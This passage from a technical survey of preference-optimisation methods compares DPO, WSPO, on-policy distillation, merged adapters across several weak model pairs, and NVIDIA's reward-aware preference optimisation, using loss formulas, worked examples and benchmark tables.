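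The DPO stage added 4.7 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. If SFT had reproduced the contrastive responses perfectly, both responses in each pair would have come from the same distribution, and the model would have had nothing to learn from DPO. Some of the remaining difference may come from the decoding method, since the contrastive responses used the top-scoring token at each position and the student's responses were sampled.

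### Copying a weak model's change

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, had earlier used the same before-and-after difference without generating text from it. Their method, WSPO, measures how much preference training changed the weak model's log-probability of a response, and trains the student to change its own in proportion. With $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{student}}$ for the two changes, the loss is

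$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\big(\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{student}}(y) - \Delta_{\text{weak}}(y)\big)^2$$

If the weak model's log-probability rose from −60 to −57 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss reaches zero when the student's log-probability has risen by 30. In theory, the best student is the one DPO would produce, with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$, from pairs in which the weak model generated the chosen response after its preference training and the rejected response before it.

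In the original tests, DPO raised a 1.5B model's Arena-Hard score from 2.4 to 4.0. Using WSPO to transfer the change DPO made to that model raised Qwen2 7B Instruct's score from 39.7 to 49.6, while training the 7B model directly on the preference data with DPO gave 39.3. WSPO also helped when the change was measured only on rejected responses.

When *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tested WSPO, however, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 35.2 to 25.6. That test replaced the outside responses with the weak model's own samples, a change that the paper acknowledges lowers WSPO's performance. WSPO's loss function may explain why. If the weak model wrote those samples after its preference training, the average change in their log-probability equals the KL divergence between the model after training and the model before it, which can't be negative. The student would then learn mainly to make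 the weak model's responses more likely, as in imitation, and a small $\gamma$ would amplify the effect. DPO avoids this by subtracting one response's change from another's.

Measuring the change on the student's own responses also avoids the problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5B model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. A 7B student wrote solutions, and at each position training favoured whichever of the student's likely next tokens had become more probable in the small model through reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the student close to its starting point.

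The student began at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, above the small model's 51.3%. Training the student to match the small model's probabilities on the student's own solutions lowered its score to about 50%, while transferring the small model's change raised it to 63.1%. The teacher and student were the same in both cases, so the results clearly compare copying a weak model with copying its improvement. However, the signal was cleaner than most weak supervision because the small model had learned from automatically checked answers.

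### Merging what several weak pairs teach

Like delta learning, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* always chooses the larger model's response, but it uses several pairs of models. Its method, preference delta aggregation, trains a separate adapter on each pair. An adapter is a compact set of changes to a model's weights, stored separately. The method splits each adapter's changes into directions and strengths, then rotates the directions to line up with those of a reference adapter. It averages the directions and strengths across adapters and recombines them into one adapter.

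The table shows results for Qwen3 8B. The reasoning experiments used DPO on three pairs of models. The search experiments, in which the student answers questions by repeatedly searching Wikipedia, used ORPO on four pairs.

| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs in one run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
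| Separate adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, rotated and merged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

The full method gained 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. Extra training doesn't explain the gain on search, since four passes over the best pair's data reached only 54.1.

Averaging may help by preserving what the adapters have in common while shrinking the quirks of individual pairs. The search adapters' weight changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.245. If all four changes were equally large and equally similar, the common part would make up about a quarter of each change's squared length but 56% of the squared length of their average. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because in the linear theory a single run on all the pairs would average the same differences, and in practice such a run did worse than the best pair.

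Merging can offset quirks that a student picks up from one pair of models, as it did with the Search-R1 pair. On a sample of MuSiQue questions, which require several searches, the student verified information 57% of the time before training and 5% of the time after training on the Search-R1 pair, even though its search score rose. Merging in the adapter from the Qwen3 pair raised the rate to 61%.

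The next table compares the seven pairs. The label column shows how often the larger model was right when exactly one of the two final answers was correct.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's score | Lead over rejected model | Correct labels | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | 67.2 | 11.9 | 66.3% | 4.7 |
| Reasoning: Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 62.7 | 9.3 | 66.8% | 2.2 |
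| Reasoning: Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 58.7 | 11.4 | 66.7% | 0.8 |
| Search: Search-R1 7B over 3B | 47.0 | 7.6 | 88.2% | 3.0 |
| Search: Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 44.2 | 6.8 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Search: AceSearcher 7B over 3B | 45.8 | 7.7 | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Search: Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 42.5 | 9.0 | 89.1% | 0.2 |

The student improved even though every chosen model scored below it, which supports the delta learning hypothesis. But the view of Pan and colleagues better fits the size of the gains, which follows the chosen model's score more closely than its lead over the rejected model. For example, the Llama search pair had the widest lead of the four pairs but the smallest gain.

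Label accuracy didn't predict the gains either, since the pair with the least accurate labels helped most. But these figures cover only about a fifth of the data, and nobody checked which response was better in the rest.

Another pair, ZeroSearch 7B over 3B, lowered the student's MuSiQue score by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn to search using a language model in place of a search engine. The paper suggests that the two models differ in ways that don't help a student because they trained against simulated engines of different difficulty. A pair from a similar training method, SSRL, also failed. But the merged models' MuSiQue scores varied by about three points between random seeds, so the 1.3-point drop could be chance.

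### What an imitation loss protects

In the search experiments in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, imitating the chosen responses from the Qwen3 pair through SFT lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 50.7 to 48.5, while ORPO on the same pairs raised it to 52.9. For Tülu 3 8B, SFT lowered the score from 48.7 to 43.8, and ORPO raised it to 51.3. ORPO includes the SFT loss, so adding the comparison between chosen and rejected responses turned a decline into a gain.

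The imitation part also helped with formatting. A search agent has to put its queries and final answers inside special tags. In early tests, DPO lowered the student's rate of correct formatting from 0.97 to 0.83, and ORPO brought it back to 0.97. The chosen responses had all passed a format check and the rejected ones had not, so the comparisons favoured correct formatting. But many rejected responses probably had correct tags too, and DPO does little to directly reinforce content that both responses share. An imitation loss reinforces everything in the chosen response, which also counters likelihood displacement.

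For the same reason, the SFT loss brings back shared errors. In the question about Mia's change, both responses contain the false product 54, and only the chosen one has the correct minus sign. Suppose the model gives "54" a probability of 5% and the minus sign 40%. The table shows the initial upward push on each token's raw score when an SFT loss with weight $w$ is added to DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

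| Token | DPO alone | $w = 0.03$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "54" (wrong) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.95 |
| "−" (right) | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.65 |

With the larger weight, training pushes harder on the wrong product than on the right sign. The balance also shifts towards imitation during training. By the time the reward gap reaches 2, DPO's push has fallen to 0.012, while imitation's push shrinks only as the tokens become more likely.

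Adding an imitation loss to a preference loss doesn't correct order noise. If an annotator marks the worse response as chosen, both losses make that response more likely.

### Matching the reward gap to the quality gap

NVIDIA dealt with several of these problems when it trained Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, even when the chosen one was good, so the developers added an SFT loss on the chosen responses. Its weight was at most 0.001, but their $\beta$ was also very small, at most 0.003. To keep the model from learning poor responses, they used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen responses when they had no known answer to check against.

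Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. DPO widens the reward gap on such pairs as it does on any other, so the model unlearns good responses that narrowly lost. NVIDIA's remedy, reward-aware preference optimisation, gives each pair a finite target. With $g$ for the reward gap and $d$ for the difference between the reward model's scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(d)\log\frac{\sigma(d)}{\sigma(g)} + \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(d)}{1-\sigma(g)}$$

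The loss is lowest at $g = d$, and each pair's weight is $\sigma(d) - \sigma(g)$. At the start of training, when $g = 0$, a pair with a score difference of $d = 0.2$ has a weight of 0.05, a tenth of its weight in DPO, while a pair with $d = 3$ has a weight of 0.45. Label smoothing would produce the same weights with an error rate of 45% for the first pair and 5% for the second.

After DPO, Nemotron-4 met every instruction in 61.7% of IFEval prompts. One round with the new loss raised this to 78.2%, and two more raised it to 79.9%. The gain can't be attributed entirely to the new loss, because these rounds started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method into a framework that includes DPO, IPO and SimPO.

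The method needs scores that measure how much better one response is than another, and a weak supervisor who only picks the better of two responses doesn't provide them. Errors in the scores also carry over to the student. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the target gap between a long answer and a short one will be too wide, and training will push the student towards longer answers.
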